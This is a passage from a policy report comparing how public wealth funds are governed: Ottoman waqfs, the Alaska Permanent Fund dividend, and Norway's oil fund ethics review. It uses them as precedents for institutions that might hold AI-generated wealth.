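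Caretakers also found a way around the law that limited most leases to one year. After fires destroyed much waqf property in Istanbul, a law of 1611–12 recognised "double rent" leases. According to Cizakca, the tenant paid a lump sum close to the property's full value, which paid for rebuilding, and then a small annual rent of between 1/30 and 1/112 of that sum. Some of these leases ran for up to 90 years, and many tenants' families came to treat the property as their own, so the waqf had in effect sold it.

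Vague deeds also allowed powerful people to capture a waqf's money by reinterpreting a few words. The founder of the Jerusalem soup kitchen dedicated it forever to "the poor and the humble, the weak and the needy" and to devout people living near the holy places. By the eighteenth century, some of the city's richest families were drawing income from it, and an Ottoman governor was on its payroll.

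Kuran accepts this evidence but argues that adapting a waqf was difficult and risky. Caretakers needed a cooperative judge and could be sued, and court records don't show the changes they never attempted. He also thinks that routine evasion taught people to tolerate corruption. This is plausible, but it makes his theory hard to refute, because a waqf that obeyed its deed counts as wasteful and one that adapted counts as encouraging lawbreaking. The theory can still be tested on adaptations that the law openly allowed, which should have improved services without encouraging bribery.

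### Rival explanations and how to test them

Other accounts of the region's history give waqfs a smaller or more beneficial role. A ggd.world review of Kuran's 2023 book lists Mongol conquest, European colonisation and American support for dictators as alternative explanations for the region's authoritarianism. Kuran replies that North Africa escaped the Mongols but is still authoritarian, that Latin America was also colonised but has since democratised, and that authoritarian rule began long before American support. These replies show that none of the three explains authoritarianism alone, but several causes could have worked together.

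A paper from the Yaqeen Institute contradicts much of Kuran's account. It describes waqfs as a dependable private system that met people's needs without political interference until new nation-states took it over or destroyed it in the nineteenth century. Kuran also discusses research by Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney that attributes Middle Eastern rulers' weak legitimacy to their reliance on slave armies. This rival explanation is especially hard to separate from Kuran's because slave armies and waqfs were part of the same political order and spread to many of the same places.

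Waqfs were not always politically passive. Broadstreet's *Religion and Political Economy in History (Part III)* reports that places with more waqf investment in the 1960s later supported Islamist parties more strongly. Waqfs had funded religious schools, which strengthened local religious leaders. The finding shows that an endowment can give political power to the people who run its services, but it does not refute Kuran's account of earlier centuries because these waqfs belonged to a modern political system.

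The most useful missing evidence for testing the economic argument is how the survival rate of real-estate waqfs compares with that of European trusts and corporations providing similar services. Historians could also compare places whose judges followed different schools of Islamic law, since only some schools allowed waqfs to sell or exchange property. If rigid rules caused the harm, waqfs should have adapted faster and lasted longer where exchanges were legal.

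Testing the political argument requires comparing towns that had similar rulers, armies and colonial histories but different amounts of waqf property. Simply comparing towns with many waqfs to towns with few would mislead, because sultans encouraged their relatives and officials to found waqfs in strategically important places. The test would also need the checks for regional patterns that Kelly applied to other studies of persistence.

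Timing is a better way to choose between Kuran's account and the Yaqeen Institute paper's. Petitions and lawsuits from before the nineteenth century should show whether residents of different neighbourhoods often acted together. If they did, and stopped after the state took over the waqfs, nationalisation is the more likely cause. Kuran reports that petitions about waqfs rarely came from people representing more than one waqf, which supports his account. But petitions about taxes, policing or food prices would be a fairer test, because they would show whether people who had no say in their waqfs had learned to organise anywhere else.

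## The Alaska Permanent Fund

The Alaska Permanent Fund is a state-owned investment fund that Alaskans created in 1976 to save part of their oil revenue. It now holds about $92 billion, and since 1982 it has paid a yearly dividend to almost every resident. Unlike the founder of a waqf, who chose its use at the start, Alaskans set up their fund before they had agreed what it was for. The fund is therefore one of the closest historical parallels to gathering AI wealth first and deciding on its use later.

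### Saving without an agreed purpose

In 1969 Alaska sold oil leases around Prudhoe Bay, on its northern coast, for $900 million, five times the state's yearly budget. The state spent the money on schools, student loans and payments to older residents, among other things, but most Alaskans thought it had wasted the money, according to Groh and Erickson's *Alaska's Permanent Fund Dividend* (2012). Far more money would arrive once a pipeline opened in 1977, and many people wanted to keep some of it away from politicians.

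Legislators first tried to create a fund by ordinary law, but Governor Jay Hammond vetoed the bill in 1975. His attorney general had advised that the state constitution banned earmarking revenue. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment by 75,588 to 38,518, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *A Legacy of Stewardship for Generations*. The amendment required at least 25 per cent of the state's oil royalties and similar income to go into the fund. The state could invest this principal, but could not spend it without another amendment. The investment income would go into the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law".

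The amendment therefore locked up the principal and left the use of the income open. Two House committee chairs wrote at the time that future legislatures would have "maximum flexibility", and could add the income to the principal or pay it out as dividends. Politicians' suggestions ranged from dams to day care centres. The state chamber of commerce hoped for investment in fishing and timber, while Hammond wanted to stop government from growing too large to support once the oil ran out. A 1977 report on polling for the governor concluded that the public wanted the fund to exist but had not decided what it was. In another poll that year, cash distribution to residents ranked 19th out of 22 possible uses.

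Legislators then argued for four years about how to invest the principal. Leading senators wanted a development bank that would lend to Alaskan businesses. The House wanted something like a savings account, so that later Alaskans could decide how to use the income. The House won in 1980, which Groh and Erickson attribute partly to luck. Oil prices had soared after the Iranian revolution, and the state had set up separate loan programmes for people who wanted cheap loans. If oil revenue had been lower, the fund might have become a bank, with borrowers as its main supporters.

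### A dividend meant to defend the fund

Hammond had wanted to pay residents a share of resource wealth since the 1960s, when he managed a local government in the fishing region of Bristol Bay. Hammond (2012), in *Diapering the Devil*, recalls a study showing that 97 per cent of local fishing income went to people who lived elsewhere. He proposed taxing the catch, investing the revenue and giving each resident one share a year in the investments. Voters rejected the tax twice and accepted it only when he offered to cut property taxes instead of issuing shares. As governor, he persuaded the legislature to raise a tax on natural gas and give residents a $150 income tax credit. He soon found that almost nobody remembered the credit, so he decided that any future dividend should be a cheque.

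One of Hammond's aims was to create "a militant ring of dividend recipients" who would stop politicians from raiding the fund. He also wanted to "pit collective greed against selective greed". He writes that in one year the state lost more money on subsidised loans to 6 per cent of its people than it paid in dividends to everyone. Hammond set out to create the kind of constituency that Campbell found among Social Security recipients.

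The legislature let Governor Hammond's first dividend bill die in 1978. When Senate committee chairs prepared to block another in 1980, he threatened to veto their favourite projects and call a special session. Overriding a governor's veto of spending takes three quarters of Alaska's legislators. The bill passed with only three of the 60 members against it. Dividends had recently ranked 19th among the public's preferred uses, and they became law largely because one elected official with a strong veto insisted on them.

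The 1980 law gave each adult $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959, so someone who had lived there for 21 years would get $1,050. Ron and Penny Zobel, two lawyers who had arrived less than three years earlier, sued. Alaska's Supreme Court upheld the law by three votes to two, but in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) the US Supreme Court found that it violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

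Hammond had prepared a replacement that paid everyone the same amount, including children. At the start of 1982, at most ten of the 60 legislators supported it. Groh and Erickson note that equal payments gave no group a special reason to campaign for the bill. Hammond threatened more vetoes and got the bill passed, and the state sent out the first payments, of $1,000 each, that year. The Zobels had defeated his preferred plan, but he thought they had probably made the fund safer by giving so many more people a reason to protect it.

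### Dividends, taxes and the 1999 vote

Legislators also repealed Alaska's personal income tax in 1980. Hammond thought this was a serious mistake, because people who pay no tax have less reason to object to wasteful spending. He later counted his failure to veto the repeal among his greatest regrets. He had let it through partly because he feared legislators would retaliate by killing the dividend.

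With no income tax, the state could respond to a fall in oil revenue by cutting services, running down its savings, introducing a new tax or using fund income that residents expected to receive as dividends. Cutting dividends takes a larger share of income from poorer families. A $1,000 cut to each person's dividend costs a family of four $4,000, which is 10 per cent of a $40,000 income but only 1 per cent of a $400,000 income. An income tax would usually take more from the richer family. It would also reach people who work in Alaska but live elsewhere, and Hammond estimated that outsiders would pay about a fifth of any new tax.

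The law set the total available for dividends by a formula:

dividend total = 0.5 × 0.21 × net income over the past five years.

If the fund earned $13 billion over five years, for example, the total payout would be about $1.37 billion, or $2,100 for each of 650,000 recipients. Averaging over five years kept one bad year in the markets from eliminating the dividend.

Politicians soon became afraid to change the formula. Hammond recounts that his successor, Bill Sheffield, came within one vote of abolishing the dividend before deciding that doing so would end his political career. Nearly every later governor promised to hold a public vote before using fund income for anything except dividends and protecting the fund against inflation.

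That vote came in September 1999, when oil revenue was low and the fund held $26 billion. The ballot question was whether the state should use some of the fund's earnings to help balance its budget after paying dividends and protecting the fund against inflation. *Alaska voters reject plan to tap trust fund*, a Reuters report in the Deseret News, said that the governor and most legislators supported the plan and that it would reduce the dividend. Ballotpedia's *Alaska Permanent Fund to Balance State Budget Advisory Question (1999)* shows that voters rejected it by 153,996 to 30,994, or about 83 per cent to 17. Legislators treated the result as binding, although legally it was not.

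Some of the 83 per cent who voted against the plan may have been willing to let the government use some of the earnings. Hammond campaigned against the plan because it did not limit how much money the state could take from potential dividends, and said he would have accepted a suitable limit. Some voters may have agreed with him, while others may have distrusted the legislature.

People had also begun to claim that the fund had always had a clear purpose. In a preamble to the 1999 question, the Alaska Legislature said that the "original intent and purpose" was to use the earnings when oil revenue declined. Before the 1976 vote, Hammond had mentioned saving for "rainy days", but in 2004 he denied that the fund was a rainy-day account and said he didn't think anyone had used the phrase back then. Because the purpose had been left open, later politicians could choose one and attribute it to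 the founders.

### Cutting the dividend

Legislators followed the dividend formula from 1983 to 2015, according to Commonwealth North's *Permanent fund has been permanent for 50 years* (2026). Then oil prices fell sharply and left the state with a deficit of several billion dollars. Governor Bill Walker proposed a smaller dividend, higher taxes on several industries and Alaska's first income tax in 35 years. Legislators could not agree on a plan. In June 2016 Walker used his veto to cut the money they had set aside for dividends from $1.362 billion to $695.65 million. Residents received $1,022 each instead of roughly $2,000.

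One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the formula entitled residents to the full payment. The state's Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (Winfree, 2017), holding that the 1976 amendment allowed the state to earmark money going into the fund but not income coming out of it. The dividend therefore had to compete for money each year like any other state programme, and the governor could veto part of it.

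Legislators had voted on the dividend money every year since 1982, apparently to avoid breaking the rule against earmarking, so they could have cut it at any time. For more than three decades, they kept to the formula more because they feared voters than because the law bound them. Once Walker had shown that a governor could halve the dividend, legislators cut it themselves in 2017.

In 2018 legislators capped what the state can take from the fund each year at a percentage of the fund's average value over several years, now 5 per cent. Many universities have similar payout rules, and the fund's trustees had long recommended this approach. If investments earn 8 per cent a year and inflation is 3 per cent, the state can take out 5 per cent without reducing what the fund can buy. But the law did not divide this money between dividends and government, and it left the old formula in place, so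 legislators have argued over the split ever since.

Kevin McCabe, a state legislator, proposed paying the full dividend under the old formula. In the 2026 session, the state House voted 23–17 against the payment, which would have been about $3,800 per person, according to McCabe's *My writing on the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend*. Nearly 600,000 people instead qualified for $1,000 plus $200 in energy relief, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

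Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026) puts the withdrawal for that year's budget and dividend at $4.0 billion. The $1,000 dividends used about $600 million of this, or 15 per cent. Full dividends would have cost about $2.3 billion, or 57 per cent, and left a $1.7 billion gap in the budget for everything else.

The fund was worth $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Over the previous year it had supplied $3.8 billion, about two thirds of the revenue that legislators could spend freely. It earned $8.2 billion in the same period, but for the second year running legislators moved none of its earnings into the protected principal to make up for inflation, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). Earnings left outside the principal can still be spent.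 There is also a dispute over whether to merge the fund's two accounts. Must Read Alaska's *The Great Debate* objects that a merger would remove the legal barrier that keeps legislators away from the principal.

### What residents say they want

In spring 2017, a few months after Walker's cut, the polling firm Harstad Strategic Research telephoned 1,004 Alaskan voters. *Executive Summary of Findings from a Survey of Alaska Voters* (Harstad, 2017) compares their answers with those of 1,014 adults whom the University of Alaska surveyed in May 1984. The share who would rather pay for government by raising income taxes than by ending the dividend rose from 29 to 64 per cent, according to Omidyar Network, a funder of the group that commissioned the 2017 survey. The share who called dividends an important source of income in their community rose from 48 to 79 per cent.

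These changes are too large to be sampling error, but the surveys were not identical. One covered adults and the other voters. The 1984 question was about what might happen by the end of the decade, whereas in 2017 the state had an actual deficit. The change between 2008 and 2017 was smaller. In 2008, 52 per cent of 801 voters preferred a state tax to using the fund for government services, and 30 per cent preferred the reverse. In 2017 the figures were 58 and 27 per cent. The six-point increase in support for a tax is only slightly larger than the margin of error for a comparison of samples this size.

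Support for the dividend was somewhat higher among people with lower incomes. In the 2017 survey, 72 per cent of people with household incomes under $50,000 said they would rather keep the dividend than avoid income taxes, compared with 58 per cent of those with incomes over $100,000, according to BIEN's *US survey shows majority support for Permanent Fund Dividend* (2017). The Economic Security Project, which commissioned the survey, promotes cash payments of this kind and calls the dividend a working model for them. Its involvement is a reason to examine how the questions were worded, but not enough reason to dismiss the answers.

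When AARP, an organisation for older Americans, asked its Alaskan members a milder question in 2021, supporters of capping dividends to help balance the budget outnumbered opponents by 15 percentage points. Supporters of an income tax with higher rates for richer people led by 18 points. AARP's members are older than most Alaskans, and its members under 65 were more likely to oppose the cap. The two surveys' results differ but are compatible, because people can accept a smaller dividend and refuse to give it up altogether.

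Politicians cut the dividend and did not bring back the income tax, which was nearly the opposite of what most voters in the 2017 survey preferred. They did so partly because Alaska's rules make it much easier to cut the dividend than to pass a tax. A governor can cut the dividend with a veto, which stands unless three quarters of legislators vote to override it, while a new tax must pass both chambers. Hammond had used the same veto power to create the dividend. Voters may also support a tax in a survey but punish the politicians who vote for one. Hammond recalls that some House members lost their seats after supporting an income tax.

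### Did the dividend capture the fund or protect it?

The main evidence that the dividend captured the debate is the order of events. In 1977, few Alaskans wanted the fund to pay dividends. Hammond pushed the dividend through, people came to rely on it, and by 2017 most would rather pay more tax than lose it. *We must elect leaders to save the PFD and the Permanent Fund* (Kawasaki, Wielechowski and colleagues, 2018) urged residents to form Hammond's "militant ring" and elect politicians who would put the dividend in the constitution. Recipients who choose officials to protect a payment gain control over who makes decisions about the fund.

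But these recipients are also the electorate and, in most Alaskans' view, the fund's owners. In the 2017 survey, 84 per cent agreed that residents were entitled to an equal share of its earnings, compared with 78 per cent in 1984. If a majority considers the alternatives and chooses the dividend, it is strange to say that the majority has captured its own fund. However, residents have never compared the alternatives on equal terms, because they have received cheques for more than forty years but have not seen what a large education endowment would have done for them. *The wishful thinking of ballot measures* (Persily, 2019) compares a public vote on the dividend to asking 12-year-olds whether they want more sweets or more homework. That is unfair to people who need the money for heating or food, but Persily is right that a vote on the dividend alone reveals little about what people would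 give up for it.

Hammond claimed the dividend saved the fund from politicians. His best evidence is the Constitutional Budget Reserve, a separate account for money from legal settlements with oil companies. It paid no dividends, and legislators had to repay anything they borrowed from it. By the time he wrote, they had reduced it from several billion dollars to about two billion and had repaid nothing, but they had left the Permanent Fund's spare earnings almost untouched.

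This comparison has two weaknesses. The constitution already protected the Permanent Fund's principal before the dividend existed, so recipients protected the earnings at most. Legislators may also have drained the reserve because they were afraid to touch those earnings. If so, the dividend changed which savings the state spent first, and may have done less to increase total savings. Walker cut the dividend in 2016 rather than draw further on savings, which fits this explanation.

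Nobody can know how large Alaska's fund would be, or what its residents would want, if the state had never paid a dividend. Legislators might have spent the earnings on subsidised loans, as Hammond feared, or kept the income tax and saved more. Comparing Alaska with other places that have oil funds helps only a little, because their governments and economies differ in many other ways. A survey of newcomers would be more informative. If people wanted the dividend much more after five years in Alaska than when they arrived, and those who left had held similar views to those who stayed, that would be good evidence that receiving the dividend changed their preferences.

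The cuts since 2016 rule out the strongest version of the capture argument. Recipients discouraged politicians from touching the formula for more than thirty years, but could not stop them once oil revenue collapsed. Alaskans can still change what the fund pays for, and over the past decade they have moved most of the yearly withdrawal from dividends to public services. But that shift has created a second group that depends on the fund. It now supplies about two thirds of the state's flexible revenue, so teachers, contractors and everyone who uses state services rely on it, alongside the nearly 600,000 people who expect a cheque. An institution that holds AI wealth could face the same problem if a government used its income to fill a temporary gap in the budget. If citizens later decided on a better use for the money, they would have to replace that income before they could spend the principal.

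## Norway's oil fund and its ethics rules

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the oil fund, is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, or state-owned investment fund. In October 2026 it held more than 22,000 billion kroner (over $2 trillion). Its money reaches households through the state budget rather than as dividends, so the fund has lasted without the "militant ring" of dividend recipients that Hammond wanted in Alaska.

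Norwegian politicians have also barred the fund from making money in some ways. Since 2004 an independent Council on Ethics has looked for companies that the fund should not own. In November 2025 parliament suspended new exclusions, partly because ministers feared that the Council would recommend selling some of the world's largest technology companies. The dispute could show whether an institution built to earn returns can change people's views about which ways of earning them are acceptable.

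### How Norway saved its oil money

Norway set up the fund in 1990 to support "long-term considerations" in the use of oil revenue, according to the Norwegian government's *Vedlegg II til kongelig resolusjon 7. november 2025* (2025). Under a 2019 law, the savings should also help finance state pensions and benefit present and future generations. In practice, withdrawals go into the general budget, and each parliament decides how to spend them.

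Norway made its first deposit into the oil fund in 1996. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg told parliament that by October 2025 the state had paid in more than 9,000 billion kroner and the investments had earned nearly 12,000 billion (Stortinget, *Stortingstidende*, 2025). He credited three political choices. The state puts all its oil and gas revenue into the fund, whereas Alaska has to save only part of its own. Parliament let the fund hold up to 40 per cent of its value in shares from 1997, and raised the limit to 70 per cent from 2017.

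Stoltenberg's other choice was the 2001 spending rule, which over time limits government withdrawals to the fund's expected return after inflation. The official estimate of that return was initially 4 per cent and has been 3 per cent since 2017. Like Alaska's cap on withdrawals, the rule is meant to preserve the fund's purchasing power.

Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the fund, but the Ministry of Finance chooses the fund's benchmark index, a list of shares and bonds in set proportions, and lets the bank depart from it only slightly. Stoltenberg attributed over 97 per cent of the fund's return to the choice of benchmark, so politicians made most of the decisions that produced that return.

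The government's budget has come to rely on these returns, and the fund was expected to pay for about 27 per cent of it in 2026. *Rapport 2025* (Ulltveit-Moe, Andreassen and Dahlquist, 2026) puts the fund's value at 4.8 times the yearly output of the mainland economy, which excludes offshore oil and gas. Three per cent of the fund is therefore worth about 14.4 per cent of mainland output. If the fund lost a third of its value, that share would be worth only 9.6 per cent. To prepare for such losses, the government aims to withdraw well under 3 per cent in a normal year.

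### How seven companies came to matter so much

The fund owns shares in nearly 8,500 companies, with an average stake of about 1.5 per cent. An index fund that owns the same fraction of every company copies the market, so a company that makes up 3 per cent of the market's value also makes up 3 per cent of the value of the fund's shares.

Suppose seven companies are worth 5 units and all the others are worth 95. The seven then quadruple in value to 20, while the others grow to 105. The seven now make up 20/125, or 16 per cent, of the market and of any fund that copies it, even though the fund's managers have bought no extra shares.

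In October 2025 the seven most valuable companies made up 16 per cent of the value of the oil fund's shares. Since shares were about 70 per cent of the fund, that was around 11 per cent of the whole, or 2,200 billion kroner. Stoltenberg said the fund would have been 1,140 billion kroner smaller without these seven companies over the previous five years. At a 3 per cent withdrawal rate, 1,140 billion kroner pays for about 34 billion kroner of public spending a year.

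That figure is a poor guide to what excluding them would cost in future. Companies usually become the world's most valuable because their share prices have risen a lot, so today's top seven will almost certainly show large past gains. If the seven earned 2 percentage points more than other shares next year, excluding them would cost the fund about 45 billion kroner, or 0.22 per cent of its value. If they earned the same, excluding them would cost nothing on average but would leave the fund less diversified.

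### Two ethical obligations

In its early years, the fund's only ethical safeguard was to invest on recognised exchanges in countries with well-developed company law. The 2004 guidelines introduced two ethical obligations, which were to manage the fund so that it creates lasting value for present and future generations and to avoid companies that cause or contribute to serious violations of ethical norms. Earning a good return has therefore counted as an ethical duty since then, so a minister can defend returns on ethical grounds.

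Some of the rules cover products, such as tobacco, coal and certain weapons. Others cover conduct, such as gross corruption, severe environmental damage and helping states break international law. Under the 2004 system, the Council investigated a company, let it respond, and published a recommendation. The board of Norges Bank then decided whether to exclude the company, put it under observation or try to influence it as a shareholder. By October 2025 the fund had excluded 180 companies.

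The ministry removes excluded companies from the benchmark, so exclusions don't make the bank's managers look worse against it. The guidelines set no limit on how much of the market the fund could exclude, and neither the Council nor the bank was supposed to weigh wider interests. The lack of a limit mattered little until the Council began to investigate some of the world's largest companies.

### From Gaza to the pause

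The war in Gaza made the fund an issue in Norway's 2025 election. That August, the newspaper Aftenposten reported that the fund had invested in a company that maintained bombers used in Gaza (Wergeland and Lydersen, *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk*, 2026). Kirsti Bergstø, leader of the Socialist Left party, said her party would not negotiate a budget with the Labour government until the fund had sold its stakes in several companies. On 25 August the fund announced that it was pulling out of five Israeli companies and Caterpillar, an American manufacturer whose bulldozers Israel had used to demolish homes. The US government objected strongly.

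Critics of the fund also wanted a review. On 13 October, ForUM (2025), a network of Norwegian civil society groups, asked Labour's members of parliament for a public committee to strengthen the rules, arguing that the thresholds for exclusion were too high. Ten days later, Stoltenberg told parliament that it was time for a review, but he was more worried about excluding too many companies than too few.

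Stoltenberg argued that it had become hard to tell when a company contributes to a violation, because technology companies sell the same cloud services to ordinary customers and to armies. A UN special rapporteur had named Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon in a report on the occupied Palestinian territories, and the Council had said it was investigating several technology companies. Stoltenberg said that a fund that could not own the world's largest companies could hardly remain a global index fund.

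Another problem was that Norway was buying fighter jets and frigates from companies that the fund excluded for helping to make nuclear weapons. Norwegians thus thought it ethical to pay these companies large sums but unethical to receive much smaller sums from them as shareholders. Stoltenberg also feared that other countries would see the fund as a political instrument and restrict its access to their markets. He added that the Council's careful procedures could be too slow when a war broke out.

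Parliament backed the pause on 4 November by 85 votes to 17, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025). Labour relied on the conservative opposition and voted against its usual allies. Labour introduced the proposal on the day of the vote, without the normal committee stage or a hearing, according to ICAN Norge's *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline from an anti-nuclear weapons campaign.

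The full resolution appears in Finansdepartementet's *Midlertidige endringer av det etiske rammeverket mv. for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2025). Parliament told the government to keep the fund global, broadly diversified and aimed at the highest possible return at acceptable risk. It also asked for a review of the ethical rules. Until new rules were ready, the Council would stop recommending exclusions and the bank would stop making them.

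Under interim rules, the Council still monitors companies by the old criteria and sends its findings to Norges Bank, but it no longer publishes them. The bank can talk to companies, vote as a shareholder and sell shares within its ordinary investment mandate. Cecilie Hellestveit resigned from the Council in response. Bjørnar Moxnes of the Red party later complained that the fund's Israeli investments had grown twice as much as the rest of the fund in the first half of 2026. The growth came from rising share prices, since the fund had reduced the number of Israeli companies it held shares in.

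### What the Gjedrem committee proposed

On 7 November 2025 the government appointed nine people to review the fund's ethics rules, led by Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank. Several members had already worked on the fund or its rules. Alexander Cappelen had helped shape the first guidelines (Halvorsen, 2025, *Alexander W. Cappelen joins review of the Oil Fund’s ethics*), and Karen Helene Ulltveit-Moe sat on the government's expert council for the fund. In its submission to the committee, the environmental organisation WWF objected that the government had assumed the fund must remain a global and mainly passive index fund.

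The committee delivered its 430-page report, NOU 2026:11, on 15 October 2026. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), a summary from the business school where Cappelen teaches, mentions no dissent among the committee's members.

The committee proposed that the Council continue to judge whether a company poses an unacceptable ethical risk, but stop recommending what to do about it. Norges Bank would choose the response. It would normally try to influence the company as a shareholder first, and could exclude it from the fund if that failed. The committee also wanted the bank to plan and rehearse its response to sudden wars.

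The bank would still publish the names of excluded companies and its reasons for excluding them. But the Council's advice to the bank would be confidential, according to *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud, 2026), an analysis for the broadcaster NRK. So the public could not learn that the bank had kept a company despite a warning from the Council.

For nuclear weapons, the committee proposed an exception for companies based in the United States, Britain and France, which are allied with Norway and recognised as nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This would allow the fund to buy shares again in Lockheed Martin, which makes Norway's F-35 fighter jets, and in BAE Systems, which is to build its frigates.

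*Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* (Schjerva, 2026) describes and criticises several other changes that would benefit large companies. Before excluding a company, Norges Bank would have to consider whether the fund could remain broad, global and diversified. It would also consider how the company's home country might retaliate, and the committee cited the American reaction over Caterpillar as an example. Selling a general-purpose product would not normally lead to exclusion, even if the customer used it for serious violations.

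The committee left the coal and climate criteria unchanged. However, *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026) reports that the Nordic Center for Sustainable Finance expects them to weaken in practice, because financial considerations could sometimes outweigh ethical ones.

### Too big to exclude

Schjerva's main objection is that the largest companies could become "too big to exclude". If one company makes up 0.01 per cent of the fund and another makes up 3 per cent, the bank could exclude the first and keep the second even if their conduct was identical. Companies would then be shielded from exclusion by the same market power that makes it important to hold them to account. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights had drawn a similar lesson from the pause.

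A defender of the proposal can reasonably reply that the two exclusions have different costs, which future Norwegians would bear. But the committee set no threshold for when size should matter, so the bank would have wide discretion. Parliament could instead decide in advance how much expected return it is willing to give up. For example, it could require the bank to exclude any company that fails the ethical test unless exclusions in total would cost more than 0.2 per cent of the fund a year. The public could then check the cost estimates, though they would still be uncertain.

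Schjerva also thinks that weighing possible retaliation would reward threats. A government may not need to impose tariffs or visa restrictions to protect its companies if Norges Bank believes that it would. Martin Sandbu, a Financial Times commentator whom Tollersrud quotes, similarly warned that weakening the Council invites domestic and foreign interests to put more pressure on Norwegian authorities. Under the old rules, the bank could easily answer such pressure because it had no authority to consider a company's political connections.

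Amnesty International's *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* calls the proposals the worst setback for the fund's human rights safeguards in twenty years, and points out that other investors watch what the fund does. The government acknowledged in the committee's mandate that many investors had followed past exclusions, and confidential advice would give them less to follow.

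The political reaction was mixed. The Red Cross called the nuclear proposal a life-threatening signal, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026). News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026) reports opposition from the Greens, the Socialist Left and the leader of Labour's youth wing. The Liberals called the nuclear recommendation "enormously problematic", while the Conservatives thought the report "a good starting point". Only the right-wing Progress Party clearly welcomed the report.

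Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said the government would take a position after a public consultation and then make a proposal, which will go to parliament. Stoltenberg has told LO, Norway's largest trade union confederation, that a new framework should apply from 2027 and build on the UN's principles for business and human rights, according to LO's *Etisk forvaltning av oljefondet*. Labour needs the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budget, but it could change the ethics rules with the conservative parties, as it did in 2025.

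### Did the fund change the debate about its own ethics?

Sandbu remarked that Norway has never been richer, yet can apparently no longer afford to invest ethically. Thirty years of returns may have weakened Norwegians' principles, but there are at least three other possible explanations for the change.

Security policy explains the proposal on nuclear weapons well. A committee discussed the conflict between arms purchases and exclusions in 2003, before the guidelines existed. In 2021 parliament voted unanimously to extend the nuclear rule to the platforms that deliver the weapons. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Norway began to rely more openly on NATO's nuclear deterrent. Stoltenberg, who led NATO for ten years, argued mainly that it was inconsistent to depend on these weapons while refusing to invest in their makers. That argument does not depend on the fund's size.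 But security policy does not explain why a cloud computing company should receive more lenient treatment because it is large.

The timing is consistent with pressure from the United States. Parliament suspended exclusions about ten weeks after the fund announced that it was divesting from Caterpillar. The committee considered the risk of foreign retaliation, and the government had warned in a white paper that other countries might see the fund as a tool of Norwegian foreign policy and take countermeasures. Fouche reports that civil society groups feared the rules would be weakened to appease President Trump. Ministers would also have good reason to play down this motive in public. But the Council was already investigating technology companies before the American reaction, so ministers might have faced the same decision without it.

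The change might also be an ordinary democratic decision. A large majority of those voting supported the pause, and Progress and the Conservatives had wanted to allow investment in nuclear weapons makers since January 2025. But Labour had just fought an election in which the loudest demand was for more exclusions, then rushed the pause through without a hearing. The politicians' vote was legitimate, but it is weak evidence that the public had changed its mind. Asking people the same poll question every few years, and telling them roughly what an exclusion would cost, would provide much better evidence.

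The fund's design best explains the treatment of large companies. According to Tollersrud, Stoltenberg said that excluding some of the world's biggest companies would conflict with the fund's purpose of being "a broad global index fund". But the founders set it up to manage oil revenue for the long term, and politicians chose index investing later as a method. The method succeeded and became part of the fund's purpose, much as some university presidents seemed to treat the size of an endowment as an achievement in itself. Parliament then protected the method before asking for an ethics review, so the committee was looking for ethical rules that would suit an index fund.

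Norway's dependence on the fund's returns made this argument more persuasive. In the October 2025 debate, Labour's Tuva Moflag told parliament that spending on schools, care for older people and pensions depended on managing the fund wisely. Still, if the fund had excluded the seven largest companies, it would have kept 84 per cent of its shares by value, spread across thousands of companies. Norway was choosing between a somewhat larger expected return and a stricter ethical standard, and it could have afforded either.

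In the terms this report uses for other holding bodies, the cost of excluding companies is a constraint, since any finance minister would face it. The case for calling the change capture is weaker. Norges Bank would gain influence over ethical decisions, but it did not need the change to protect its performance figures, and elected politicians started the process. Confidentiality is the most worrying part, because parliament would find it harder to notice if the bank began to use its discretion badly.

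Future cases could help show which explanation is right. If the bank keeps large companies from small countries but excludes small American ones, the index probably explains its decisions. If it spares American companies of every size, fear of retaliation is more likely. Testing this would require access to the Council's confidential assessments, because outsiders otherwise see only the companies the bank excluded.

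### What parliament can still decide

Despite the arguments over ethics, the fund has done its original job very well. Stoltenberg noted that many countries with similar resource wealth spent too much too fast. Norway has saved for thirty years through many changes of government, and well over half of the fund now comes from investment returns rather than oil. Norway has relied mainly on a spending guideline with broad support, whereas Alaskans needed a constitutional amendment to protect their fund's principal. In 2017 Norwegian politicians lowered the amount the guideline allows them to spend from 4 to 3 per cent of the fund.

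Parliament has also kept control. The suspension of exclusions came only twelve days after Stoltenberg's speech, and a later majority could restore the old system as quickly. Most of the wealth is in shares and bonds that the fund can sell, whereas Franklin's first payout in Boston paid for a school that needed more money. Norway's fund compares well with any of the older institutions in leaving later people a choice.

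The budget is the main obstacle to a larger change of direction. If parliament spent half the fund on one large project, its yearly withdrawals would fall by about half, and it would have to raise taxes or cut spending to fill a gap of around 13 per cent of the budget. A 2022 Norwegian government report warned that future returns may fall while pressure to withdraw money grows. Politicians might then find it even harder to accept a lower return for ethical reasons.

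A Norwegian citizens' panel proposed that the fund put a fixed percentage into sustainable investments in developing countries, accepting higher risk and lower returns, according to Reuters. The panel also wanted new guidelines for using the money in the budget and in crises such as wars and pandemics. Its members were free to question the fund's financial goal, which parliament had told the government to preserve before the Gjedrem committee began its work. A body that holds AI wealth would need similarly open reviews if people are to decide what the wealth is for, as well as which companies the body may own.

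## The OpenAI Foundation

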